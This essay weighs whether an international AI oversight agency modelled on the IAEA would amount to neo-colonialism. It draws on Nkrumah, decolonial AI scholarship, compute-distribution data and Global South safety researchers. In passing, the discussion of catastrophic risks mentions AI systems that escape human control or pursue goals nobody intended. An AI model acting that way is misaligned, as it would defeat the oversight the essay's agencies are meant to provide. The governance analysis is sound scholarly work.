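# Would an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA be a form of neo-colonialism?

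## The atomic agency, the proposal to copy it for AI, and the meaning of neo-colonialism

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international organisation that would oversee advanced artificial intelligence roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees nuclear technology. Company founders, scholars and the UN Secretary-General have argued for one since 2023, though their designs differ a good deal. Some critics reply that any such agency would be neo-colonial because a few rich, mostly Western states would write the rules, and the formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America would have to follow them. Whether these critics are right depends on what the agency would do, who has AI, and what "neo-colonial" means.

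### The IAEA

The IAEA dates from 1957 and has its headquarters in Vienna. Under its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, it has three main jobs.

The IAEA's best-known work is safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures that check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors then check the declaration, for instance with equipment that confirms that spent fuel is still in its cooling pond. Under the Statute alone, safeguards cover only what a state obtains through the IAEA and anything else states ask the agency to inspect. Most states now have a wider duty under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other parties to accept safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and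 carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites.

The IAEA also writes safety standards to protect health and limit danger to life and property. Under its Statute, these standards apply to the agency's own operations and to any project that uses material, equipment or information obtained through the agency. They apply to a country's other nuclear activities only if the country asks.

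The agency's aid programme, called technical cooperation, helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming, water and power. In 2024 the IAEA supported 151 countries and territories through it, including 36 of the least developed countries. Health and nutrition was the largest area of work, followed by food and agriculture, so a country with no reactor and no plan to build one can still have a reason to be a member. The Statute forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its help if they conflict with the Statute, and requires it to bear in mind the special needs of "under-developed areas".

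Three organs run the agency. The General Conference meets once a year, and every member has one vote. It admits new members, elects part of the Board, and approves the budget or sends it back; on most other matters it can only discuss and recommend. The Board of Governors has 35 members, some of which hold seats because they lead in nuclear technology, while the rest are elected by region. The Board has the authority to carry out the agency's functions, appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval, and controls the Secretariat. The Secretariat is the agency's staff, which may not take instructions from any government.

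Article IV makes the sovereign equality of all members a founding principle, yet the Conference, in which all members vote, is weaker than the Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports that developing countries have disputed the Board's make-up since before the agency opened. Membership is close to universal. The IAEA (2025) counted 180 members in September 2025. A year later the Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd, subject to the deposit of its formal acceptance, according to *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), on the Chinese news site 华声在线. With 190 states under safeguards in 2024 and 180 members in 2025, at least ten states accepted inspection by an organisation in which they had no vote. They could apply to join, since Article IV opens membership to any state that the Board recommends and the Conference approves.

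### The proposal for AI

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind a body that would inspect the largest AI projects, set safety standards for them or, in some versions, share the benefits with poorer countries. The idea spread in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed such an agency for "superintelligence" and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A recurring argument for the comparison is that both technologies promise great benefits and great harm, that the worst harms would fall on whole societies, and that the rivalry for leadership in AI resembles the Cold War arms race.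 Recurring objections are that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, and that AI is digital and hard to detect. Critics also note that companies do much of the research and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because people can learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for one global body had faded. It expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead, in which dissatisfied states can choose whichever suits them or set up rivals.

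Several of the nuclear-inspired plans rely on a club of technologically advanced states that would control the inputs to AI. Such a club could widen the already wide gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. Hatz notes that critics have made the same complaint about the nuclear order.

### Who has frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers reserve the term for those whose abilities could also threaten public safety. Building and running these models takes compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips, often measured in arithmetic operations. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), calls compute a critical input at every stage from development to deployment. Chips are physical objects that cross borders and sit in buildings,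 so many governance plans treat them as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium.

Most of them are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone there, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% to all other countries. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

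Researchers at Oxford mapped where nine leading cloud companies offer AI computing for rent. They found it in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 24 had hardware for training models and nine had only the kind suited to running them. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Of the 132 hubs, 26 were in the United States, but American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, as The Decoder reports in *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. American companies therefore ran at least 61 hubs outside the United States. The map leaves out private and government clusters and counts small and large hubs equally, so it shows which countries have nothing to rent at home better than it shows how much the others have.

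Hosting matters for regulation as well as for industry. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, starts from the observation that a government can more easily impose rules on machines in its own territory. A government with no such machines has to influence AI by other means or accept rules made by others.

The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in AI models than in chips. Chinese companies produced 30 notable models in 2025, twice as many as the year before, and American companies produced 50, even though private investment in AI was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. The Next Web (2026) reports these figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index. In March 2026 the best American model led by just 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

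The AI frontier is out of reach for most developing countries in the near term, according to Polity's summary of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The World Bank's own page for the report (2026) adds that these countries can benefit without building the largest models, provided they adapt AI to their own languages and institutions. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024).

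But some rich countries also have little AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* shows that Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in May 2025. Germany depends on American chips and cloud companies, but hardly anyone would call it a neo-colony for that reason alone. Neo-colonialism must therefore involve more than dependence on foreign technology.

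### Nkrumah's definition

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain in 1957, gave the classic account of neo-colonialism in *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965), which he wrote while president of Ghana. He described a neo-colonial state as one that is "in theory, independent and has all the outward trappings of international sovereignty", while outsiders direct its economy and, through the economy, its policy.

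In an extreme case, foreign troops may direct the state, but more often the means are economic. The dominant power may make the state buy its manufactured goods and shut out competing ones, pay part of the cost of running the government, place civil servants where they can dictate policy, or control foreign exchange through the banks. In a later chapter, Nkrumah adds political, religious, ideological and cultural methods. These are relevant to critics' fear that an AI agency would spread Western values as well as serve Western interests. The controlling power does not have to be the old colonial one. Nkrumah wrote that control of South Vietnam had passed from France to the United States, and that a group of international financial companies controlled the Congo.

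Nkrumah's list does not include international regulation, and the closest item on it is the foreign official with power over policy. Applying the charge to an AI agency requires a slightly wider definition, in which neo-colonialism is outside control of a formally independent country's policy or economy through money, technology, trade or rules instead of direct rule. This extension is fair, because Nkrumah accepted that the methods vary and cared mainly about who was in control.

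Under colonial rule, by contrast, the colony has no sovereignty even on paper. Nkrumah thought neo-colonialism was worse in one way, because an imperial government at least had to explain at home what it did abroad, and it protected those who served it in the colony. He wrote that neo-colonialism brings "power without responsibility" to those who practise it and "exploitation without redress" to those who suffer it.

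Neo-colonialism is harder to distinguish from ordinary inequality of power, because every small country deals with larger ones on terms it would not have chosen. Nkrumah did not object to foreign capital. Non-aligned states such as Ghana accepted it if it served a plan their own government had drawn up, and he granted that the investor might earn more there than in a neo-colonial state. "The question is one of power," he wrote. On this view, a ministry that buys American chips or adopts a foreign technical standard gives up nothing essential unless the seller can use the sale to decide the ministry's policy.

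His theory does not automatically condemn international agencies either. He called multilateral aid the only effective form of aid, but said that rivalry among the neo-colonial powers made it impossible. He also held that neo-colonial investment widens the gap between rich and poor countries, but this does not follow from his definition, since a country could well grow richer while others direct its policy. So showing that an AI agency would cost poor countries money, or give them generous aid, does not establish whether it would control them.

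A related term, "digital colonialism", is a criticism of companies more than of regulators. Effoduh and colleagues, who cite a 2019 article by Michael Kwet, explain it as the extraction of data and resources from the Global South by firms of the Global North, with little benefit to the places they come from. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* extends the criticism to the insecure and badly paid work behind AI systems and to the environmental damage from mining and data centres. Critics often propose more regulation as the remedy, and *Artificial intelligence colonialism* ends with a call for AI governance that puts workers' rights and ecological preservation first. Someone who believes the AI industry is colonial can therefore want an international agency for that reason, but may also fear that the same companies would end up writing its rules.

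### The Global South, with or without China

The Global South is the usual name for the mostly poorer, mostly once colonised countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific. There is no official list, and older groupings were different. In a Wall Street Journal passage that Nkrumah quotes, the International Monetary Fund's "less developed" countries of 1965 included Latin America and nearly all of Africa, the Middle East and "non-Communist Asia", but not China. South Africa was among the "other developed areas". The interests of countries in the Global South differ on AI, as on much else. Brazil and South Africa, for example, have AI computing for rent on their own territory, unlike their neighbours.

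China's place among developing countries is contested. It calls itself a developing country, remembers a century of foreign encroachment, and negotiates at the UN with the developing countries' caucus as "the Group of 77 and China". But it also has the world's second-largest economy, a permanent seat on the Security Council, nuclear-weapon-state status under the NPT, and more AI compute than any country except the United States. Economists sometimes leave it out of totals for developing countries for that reason. One analysis that Effoduh and colleagues cite estimated that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which developing countries other than China would receive about $1.7 trillion.

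An agency under Chinese leadership is an agency of the South if China belongs to the South, but it may be the instrument of one more great power if China does not. Under Nkrumah's definition, the controlling power could be any state or even a group of companies, so the agency's control needs examining however China is classified.

### Five questions

Readers can use five questions to test whether the IAEA, a proposed AI agency, or a single government's trade rules meet the definition.

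- Who writes the rules? Neo-colonial policy comes from outside the country that has to follow it. Authorship also affects what the rules are about. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI's dangers have received more attention in international governance than its benefits partly because prominent initiatives include too few policymakers from the Global South.
- Whom do the rules bind? If the authors accept the same limits as everyone else, they bear some of the cost of a bad rule. If they exempt themselves, they have what Nkrumah called power without responsibility.
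- Who gains? Nkrumah's complaint was that foreign capital served exploitation instead of development. An agency could likewise protect the lead of the states and companies that already have frontier AI, or it could spread the benefits.
- Can a state refuse without heavy loss? A neo-colonial state is free on paper. Its freedom to stay out of an agency is worth little if staying out means losing chips, cloud services or trade.
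- Can the governed change the rules? Redress is what Nkrumah found missing. A country that starts with a poor bargain but has the votes to improve it is in a different position from one that can only petition.

Effoduh and colleagues use four tests for justice in AI: how an arrangement allocates benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in standards, and whether it builds capacity in poorer countries. These overlap with the questions about authorship and gain. They cover refusal less because they concern fair distribution. An arrangement can be unfair without amounting to control, and a generous agency could still control its members if none could leave without serious harm to itself.

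An invented example shows how the answers can conflict. Suppose that 150 states belong to a Compute Safety Organisation. A council of the ten members with the most compute writes its rules, and the other 140 may comment but not vote. The rules bind every operator of a data centre above a certain size, and most of the burden falls on the council's own countries because nearly all such centres are there. A levy on the largest AI developers pays for computing time for hospitals and universities in poorer member states. Any country may stay out, but members then stop selling it AI chips and renting it computing power. An amendment needs the consent of all ten council states.

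The rules would hardly affect an African member state whose only data centre is modest and below the size limit, and the levy would help its hospitals. The organisation therefore does well on the questions of who bears the rules and who gains. It does badly on the other three, and these failures make each other worse. If the council lowered the size limit next year and brought the data centre under inspection, the country could not vote the change down, and leaving would cut off its supply of chips. Nkrumah, who saw power as the issue, would have had strong grounds for suspicion even with the levy. The charge of neo-colonialism would lose much of its force if one clause were changed to let countries outside the organisation go on buying chips. The council would be just as exclusive, but some of the other 140 members might leave over a rule they disliked.

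## The argument that an AI agency would be neo-colonial, and the replies to it

Many of the works that critics cite against an AI agency are about AI companies and their use of data and labour, or about AI rules in general. They can support the charge of neo-colonialism against an agency only with further assumptions about what it would do.

### Who is criticising what

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, write mainly about AI itself. Their central term is "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they look for it in automated decision systems, the badly paid labelling of training data, the testing of unfinished software on people with little legal protection, AI for development, and AI governance. On governance, they ask whom AI rules protect and who can write them. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, discusses these questions at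 length. She criticises the "inclusive AI governance" of bodies such as UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but does not discuss an inspectorate.

Nor does *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, Ahmed's 2024 essay about Western experts who bring ready-made AI rules to countries they see as needing rescue. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, draw on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of legal scholarship which holds that international law has sustained the hierarchies of empire. Most of their essay is about data, labour and biased algorithms, but near the end they favour a global institution. They see an opportunity in a UN treaty on AI, provided that it redistributes authority and gives the Global South fair representation in setting standards.

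Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese expert who has worked on AI strategy with the African Union, warns of "colonial AI". In Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), he said that colonialism meant control of resources, knowledge and the terms of exchange, and that he sees all three in African AI today. He is criticising the technology and the people who sell it. In an earlier interview, UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, he complained that foreign companies use African data without involving local people. He was a member of the UN's advisory body on AI at the time, so he is very unlikely to have objected to global governance as such.

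*Who watches the watchers*, an essay from a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South, directly criticises the idea of an "IAEA for AI". It argues that the proposals concentrate on what to monitor and neglect who may inspect and who may contest the result.

The argument often applies criticisms of the AI industry to the agency that would regulate it, though the agency might serve the companies or restrain them. It also often conflates coloniality with neo-colonialism. Coloniality, as Mohamed and colleagues use the word, covers inherited habits of thought and culture, which can persist without anyone directing them. Neo-colonialism in Nkrumah's sense requires control by an outsider, so an agency that had all these habits but controlled nobody would not be neo-colonial.

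Applied to an agency, the critics' case consists of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: rich countries would draft the rules, and the rules would reflect Western values, protect whoever is already ahead, and prioritize distant catastrophes over present harms.

### Rules drafted without the South

The claim about drafting rests on the principle that people should help make the rules they live under. On this argument, Northern governments and institutions wrote the existing AI rules largely by themselves, and an agency would take over those rules and the experts behind them. Most of its members would therefore live under rules that others had written.

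There is fairly good evidence that developing countries are under-represented in existing AI rules. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia under-represented. Png cites an inventory in which Europe and North America account for 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4%. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) concluded that the many recent high-level AI events, except the summit in India, had helped to create a framework that marginalises many developing countries' priorities.

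An agency may not inherit the problem. Effoduh and Mudeyi's main examples are the OECD's AI Principles and the EU's AI Act, which they say were written in boardrooms in Brussels, Washington and Beijing with little or no input from the South. But China belongs to neither the OECD nor the EU, and neither organisation claims to represent the world. An agency open to every state would differ from them in this respect. Png notes that the developing countries' coalitions at the UN, such as the Group of 77, represent two-thirds of UN members. If each state had one vote, they could carry most decisions. She also objects to the idea that the South has only received norms from others, since its governments helped shape the UN and have often blocked proposals that did not suit them.

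Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, go further and see a global framework as protection for smaller countries, which could use it to pool their interests and negotiate jointly with great powers and corporations. Without a framework, these countries would have to accept whatever the AI superpowers decided about their rights and needs.

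GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* weighs the case for inclusion against an argument for leaving most countries out. The argument is that fewer parties reach agreement sooner, and that most of the risk comes from the few countries that host the leading companies. This reasonably supports letting the United States and China negotiate limits on their own laboratories, but it does not entitle them to write rules for other countries.

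Critics answer that countries can have seats without having power. Png calls this the "paradox of participation": an institution can include the right number of people from each region while the same few still set the agenda and distribute the money. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a former IAEA insider, describes a similar problem in Vienna, where senior officials from poor countries sat at the decision-making tables but many of their countries had few trained specialists in the fields these officials governed. It predicts the same problem on the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

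*Who watches the watchers* draws on 128 arms-control agreements, which Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi, a member of the author's team, coded for access (the authority to inspect), burden (how much reporting and compliance is required) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Bilateral agreements had the most inspection and the heaviest obligations, while multilateral agreements gave their members more consultation but weaker powers to inspect. The author fears that an AI agency would give most states a complaints procedure and leave real inspection to the countries with the compute.

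The coding records which mechanisms an agreement contains but, as the author admits, not whom they burden. This is a serious limit, because in the best-known two-party treaties the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, which is heavy verification but nothing like colonial rule. The pattern is a good reason to write rights of appeal into an agency's founding treaty, but it does not establish that poor countries have been the usual victims.

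The drafting record would be better evidence of whether an agency was neo-colonial than its membership list, because it would show who tabled the first text, whose amendments survived, and how many delegations had their own technical staff. The neo-colonial claim would be wrong if Southern states had rewritten major clauses, even if the agency had its headquarters in Geneva, but right if states had only been offered a finished American or European text to sign, even if 190 of them signed it.

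### Whether consent answers the charge

Defenders of international agencies usually reply that treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so a country that dislikes the terms can stay out. At the 2019 G20 summit, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not think it represented their interests. Mohamed and colleagues cite this as evidence of exclusion, but it is also evidence that governments in the Global South can refuse agreements they dislike.

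The critics' main rejoinder is that consent means little when bargaining power is very unequal. If refusal would harm the weaker side greatly and the stronger side hardly at all, the stronger side can set the terms. The weaker side then signs because the alternative is worse, and that alternative may be dreadful. History partly supports this, since European powers acquired much of their African territory through treaties that local rulers had signed. TWAIL scholars such as Antony Anghie, on whom Png draws, argue that ideas formed in the colonial era still shape international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force, but not one obtained by economic pressure, although a group of developing countries tried to have economic pressure included.

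Effoduh and Mudeyi's modern example is the bilateral investment treaty, in which a state promises to protect foreign investors. They argue that African governments signed such treaties and then found that they could not regulate foreign technology companies as they wished. But they also report that Nigeria has a data protection regulation that requires companies to keep certain data in the country. This somewhat weakens the example, since the treaties may discourage regulation but have not prevented it.

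The pressure could be greater for AI. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction by the investor and writer Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied most of their AI software, China or the United States, and would in effect become its economic dependants. A government in that position might join an agency because the supplying country told it to.

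Inequality cannot invalidate consent by itself, however, or no small country could make a valid agreement with a large one. That would rule out the UN treaty that Effoduh and Mudeyi want. A better test is whether a country can refuse without ending up worse off than before. A stingy offer of computing time passes that test, and the chip cut-off by the hypothetical Compute Safety Organisation fails it. TWAIL scholars could object that this test takes for granted a starting point that colonialism created. This is a strong argument for better terms, and perhaps for compensation. But a country that can refuse a stingy offer still makes its own policy, which was Nkrumah's concern.

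The relevant evidence is therefore what happened to states that refused to take part. The Osaka case is encouraging but limited, because all three countries are large economies that others want to trade with. It would be stronger evidence if a small, aid-dependent state declined to join an agency and kept its cloud contracts and loans.

### Western values

Ahmed gives the fullest version of the claim about values. Rules about AI contain judgements about privacy, fairness and the proper role of the state. The people who write them come mostly from the West and take their own judgements to be universal, so they export them as "golden standards" for other countries to copy. She calls this "ethical imperialism" and argues that countries that keep importing rules do not develop the expertise to write their own.

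Gwagwa and Mollema divide the harm into cultural imposition, in which the centre forces its AI frameworks on the periphery, and hermeneutical injustice, in which the centre refuses to count the periphery's ways of understanding AI as knowledge. They use "colonialism" as an instructive metaphor, not as a literal description of exported laws, and say that Western values are "not wrong per se".

That remark points to the usual reply, that a rule's origin does not determine its merit. Privacy is a good test because critics often call it a Western preoccupation. When the Kenyan government introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged it in court. According to Png, they argued that the system violated the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination in Kenya's own constitution. She adds that South Africans have their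 own reasons to worry about identity databases, since the apartheid government used a population register to segregate them by race. The history behind the value differs from Europe's, and the best law may differ too, but the value is hardly foreign. Effoduh and Mudeyi also complain that AI ethics dwells on privacy and transparency, but they object to the order of priorities. They want Southern countries to go beyond Europe's data protection law and also take control of the economic value of data.

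A critic can accept all this and still object to a rule being imposed. Gwagwa and Mollema borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, on which someone dominates others by being able to restrict their choices arbitrarily, whether or not those others notice. On this account, even a wise rule would be domination if it came from a body that answers to nobody. The reply about merit therefore justifies a rule's content but not how it was made, so it still matters whether states can vote on the rules and leave the agency.

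Another reply is that an agency for frontier AI may need much less agreement on values than a regulator of content would. Governments disagree deeply about blasphemy, pornography and criticism of the state, so a world standard for what chatbots may say would have to favour some governments' values over others'. Whether a model can help an amateur make a virus, or can break into a power grid, is a factual question that can be tested, and the governments of Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Sweden all have reason to want the answer.

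The reply works better for measuring a dangerous ability, which is mostly technical, than for deciding how much danger to accept. A country short of doctors may reasonably take more risk with a medical model than a country with plenty of them. Gwagwa and Mollema argue that even the idea of a "worst case" depends on culture. Some safety work is also openly about values. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) explain that developers adjust their models with human ratings or written principles, both of which reflect the culture of the people who supply them. They cite research that found markedly more secular values in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo than in its predecessor GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. An agency that certified models as "aligned with human values" would have to decide which people's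 values to use.

Gwagwa and Mollema propose agreement on AI's main benefits and harms, taking the South's experience into account, and on procedures and essential standards. Png mentions a looser alternative in which countries adopt comparable standards instead of universal ones. Either approach would leave much to national law.

Researchers could measure how much of an imposition an agency's standards would be. They could show the agency's draft tests and thresholds to regulators and ordinary citizens in, say, twenty countries and compare the answers by region. If nearly everyone objects to the same models, the claim about values has little bearing on safety testing. Sharp disagreement over thresholds would support the critics on that point and show which decisions to leave to governments.

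### Táíwò's objection

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks people make this kind of charge far too often. His *Against Decolonisation* (2022) suggests that it may be time to discard the idea of decolonisation in philosophy and elsewhere. According to the publisher's summary, he holds that decolonisation began as a struggle against direct political and economic control and has since become a catch-all that "denies African agency". Treating every idea that once passed through Europe as still belonging to Europe implies that Africans who adopt one must have been duped.

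Táíwò's argument depends on a distinction between two meanings of "decolonisation", which the review essay *Against Decolonization* sets out. He supports what he calls Decolonisation1, which is self-government in politics and economics. Decolonisation2 requires formerly colonised people to give up any idea, language or institution that keeps "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past". African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* explains that he would keep the word only for its original meaning. His account of West African history supports the distinction. In the Times Higher Education interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, he said that modernity reached West Africa through Christian missions led by returning Africans, and that colonialism then "subverted" it. On this account, rejecting modern institutions as colonial gives the colonisers credit for something they obstructed.

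Táíwò did not write about AI agencies, but when applied to them, his argument is strongest against the claim about Western values, which falls under Decolonisation2. It does not excuse an agency that dictates a country's economic policy, because that would violate self-government in the sense he defends.

In 2025 Effoduh and Mudeyi praised the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as "an act of defiance against digital coloniality". A year later, Effoduh's *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (2026) examined the same strategy along with national ones and argued that emerging African frameworks reproduce colonial hierarchies because they translate foreign models with little adaptation. The drafters may well have copied too much. But if a strategy that African governments wrote for themselves is colonial because it resembles foreign ones, it is hard to imagine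 an international agency that would not be colonial too.

Critics can fairly reply that people can choose freely and still be choosing from a list somebody else drew up. Donors pay for some kinds of policy advice and not others, and Ahmed describes well-funded spokespeople in South Africa who present themselves as African voices while suiting international donors. Reviewers of Táíwò's *Against Decolonisation* divided along similar lines. Marshall (2022), in *Decolonization and its discontents*, thought the argument lively but flawed. Another reviewer thought it scarcely debatable that structures of domination persist, but asked whether writing against them moves former colonies forward. For an AI agency, asking African officials what they wanted, what alternatives they had, and why they chose as they did would be a better test than whether the result looks Western.

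### Closing the path to latecomers

The claim about latecomers concerns economic self-government, so Táíwò's objection hardly affects it. AI brings wealth and bargaining power, and an agency would make the present ranking of countries and companies in AI permanent. The leaders got ahead when few rules applied to them. An agency would now require licences, tests and reports, which large companies could easily afford but which might put a new company out of business. It might also ban some kinds of development, which would hurt only those who had not yet done it.

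Mohamed and colleagues call regulation "dispossession" when it concentrates power and assets in a few hands, and they report concern that the spread of the OECD's principles favours first movers. Png points to older barriers with a similar effect. High patent licence fees make it harder for poor countries to adapt foreign technology. The large American platforms also put most of their network connection points in rich countries, which raises costs for internet providers elsewhere. OpenAI's founders were early advocates of an agency, which lends some support to the suspicion that it too would favour first movers, though a company can also support a rule because it is sensible.

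The best reply is that poverty already keeps poorer countries from building the most advanced AI. A UN Development Programme analysis, reported by the Social Science Research Council, found that only about 5% of African AI researchers can get the computing power they need. About 1% have specialised chips on site, 4% can pay for limited cloud access, and the other 95% rely on shared or free tools. A limit on the world's largest training runs would restrict only the leading developers, because no one else is close to reaching it. An agency also need not cover everything. Under a 2026 proposal from the National University of Singapore, it would not license every model.

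But limits tend to stay in force after the conditions that prompted them have changed. As chips become cheaper, a threshold that only five companies reach this year may later apply to a Brazilian or Nigerian laboratory, just when it becomes a competitor. Restrictions on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and adapt, could do more damage, and sooner, because a university that cannot afford to train a large model can often afford to adapt one. A ban on publishing the most capable models might be justified if they were dangerous enough, but it would least affect the countries that build their own.

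Whether an agency protected incumbents would depend on details that its treaty would have to state, such as whether the threshold rises as the frontier moves, who can change it, whether small developers pay for their own tests, and whether members get computing power in return for accepting limits. Economists could later compare how many new developers appeared in member and non-member countries, but they would also need a realistic estimate of what would have happened without the agency. If African laboratories would have fallen further behind without one, their position under it would not show that its rules held them back.

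### Distant catastrophe and present harms

Critics also object to an agency's likely priorities. Most designs aim to prevent catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. But AI already does harm, much of it in the Global South. Money and diplomatic attention are limited, so critics argue that an agency devoted to catastrophe would divert them from those harms to the dangers the rich fear.

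The present harms are easy to document. Effoduh and Mudeyi describe content moderators in Kenya who review horrifying material to train AI systems, with little pay and inadequate psychological support. Mohamed and colleagues recall that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection there was weaker than in Britain. They ask why such practices drew international attention only once they affected Western democracies. They also criticise early AI guidelines such as the Asilomar principles of 2017, which concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They consider both issues critical, but say the guidelines ignored that conflict zones in developing countries are the first to feel risks to peace and security.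 A summary of an article by Richard Seymour, published on Africa Is Country's *AI* page in September 2026, makes a more hostile version of this argument, saying that warnings of extinction from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI "distract from the real damage AI is already doing".

The most detailed reply comes from Abungu and colleagues, several of them connected with the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety from Kenya. Highly capable AI, they argue, will affect countries that build none of it, and will often affect them worse. In 2024 they expected systems that outperform people at many economically useful tasks within five to ten years, and they described six dangers:

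- Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour, on which many poorer countries have built their exports.
- Armed conflict could become deadlier. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone.
- Governments could use AI to watch, censor and intimidate their opponents at very low cost.
- People could be easier to manipulate where trust in technology is high and schooling is short.
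- Western cultures could become still more dominant.
- Systems with goals that nobody intended could cause mass death or even human extinction.

Only the last of these resembles the catastrophe that Seymour's article dismisses as a distraction. The others are larger versions of harms the critics describe, so present and future harms are less distinct than both sides often suggest. Abungu and colleagues also reject the idea that concern for the far future is distinctively Western. They note that many communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for future generations, and they think it would be particularly unjust if people there died from a technology that mainly benefits others.

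They doubt that poorer countries can protect themselves by domestic law. As far as they knew in 2024, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. People can get around a national ban on an online model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. This supports international action of some kind, and it changes the usual picture, in which rich countries inspect poor ones as colonial powers did. If an agency could really inspect the largest AI projects, Ghana and Bolivia, as members, would gain some oversight of American and Chinese companies.

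Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies, and coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western governments, but they do not propose an agency. They show that poorer countries have a stake in frontier safety, but not whether an institution dominated by the frontier states would protect it. *Who watches the watchers* argues that even a fair inspection system would depend on others for enforcement, and that a permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against itself or an ally. It still holds that fairness is more urgent because the danger is shared. A state that left the nuclear order could make itself safer by building its own bomb, but building another AI would not protect a state from a misaligned one.

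Inspectors looking for dangerous capabilities would also do nothing about wages in Nairobi. The same is true of aviation safety inspectors, and it is an objection to inspecting laboratories only if the inspections use resources that would otherwise have gone to workers. Researchers could use budgets and agendas to test the claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harm. A fall in spending on labour standards and on work against bias and surveillance after governments took up frontier safety would support the claim. Spending on both might instead rise together as ministers start to take AI seriously, which would suggest that work on one helps the other.

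### Governments that would rather not be inspected

Anti-colonial language is also useful to people in power. A government that watches journalists with facial recognition has an incentive to call foreign inspectors imperialists. African Liberty (2026) asks whether Africans should be more afraid of their own corrupt leaders and how they might use AI. Abungu and colleagues cite reports of AI surveillance against journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and warn that weak courts and underfunded civil society would do little to stop worse abuses. Among critics of AI colonialism, Effoduh and Mudeyi write that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers, and Png warns that governments and their citizens often want different things.

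If a rule's Western origin does not settle its merit, neither does the self-interest of a minister who rejects it. A dictator may be right that a treaty is lopsided. But the charge of neo-colonialism concerns a country's independence, and a ruler can defend that independence while denying his own citizens any say in government.

One way to judge whether a government that refuses inspection is defending self-government is to look at whom else it answers to. Kenyan organisations challenged their country's identity system in court under the Kenyan constitution. A government subject to that kind of challenge could plausibly say that it turned away an AI agency's inspectors because it preferred its own safeguards. A government that also ignored its courts, shut out regional human rights bodies and jailed reporters who asked about its cameras would have a much weaker claim. The distinction would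 matter a great deal if the agency examined how states use AI on their own people, but less if it inspected only the largest AI developers, because few governments in the Global South would then have anything to hide from it.

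## The founding of the IAEA and the seats on its Board

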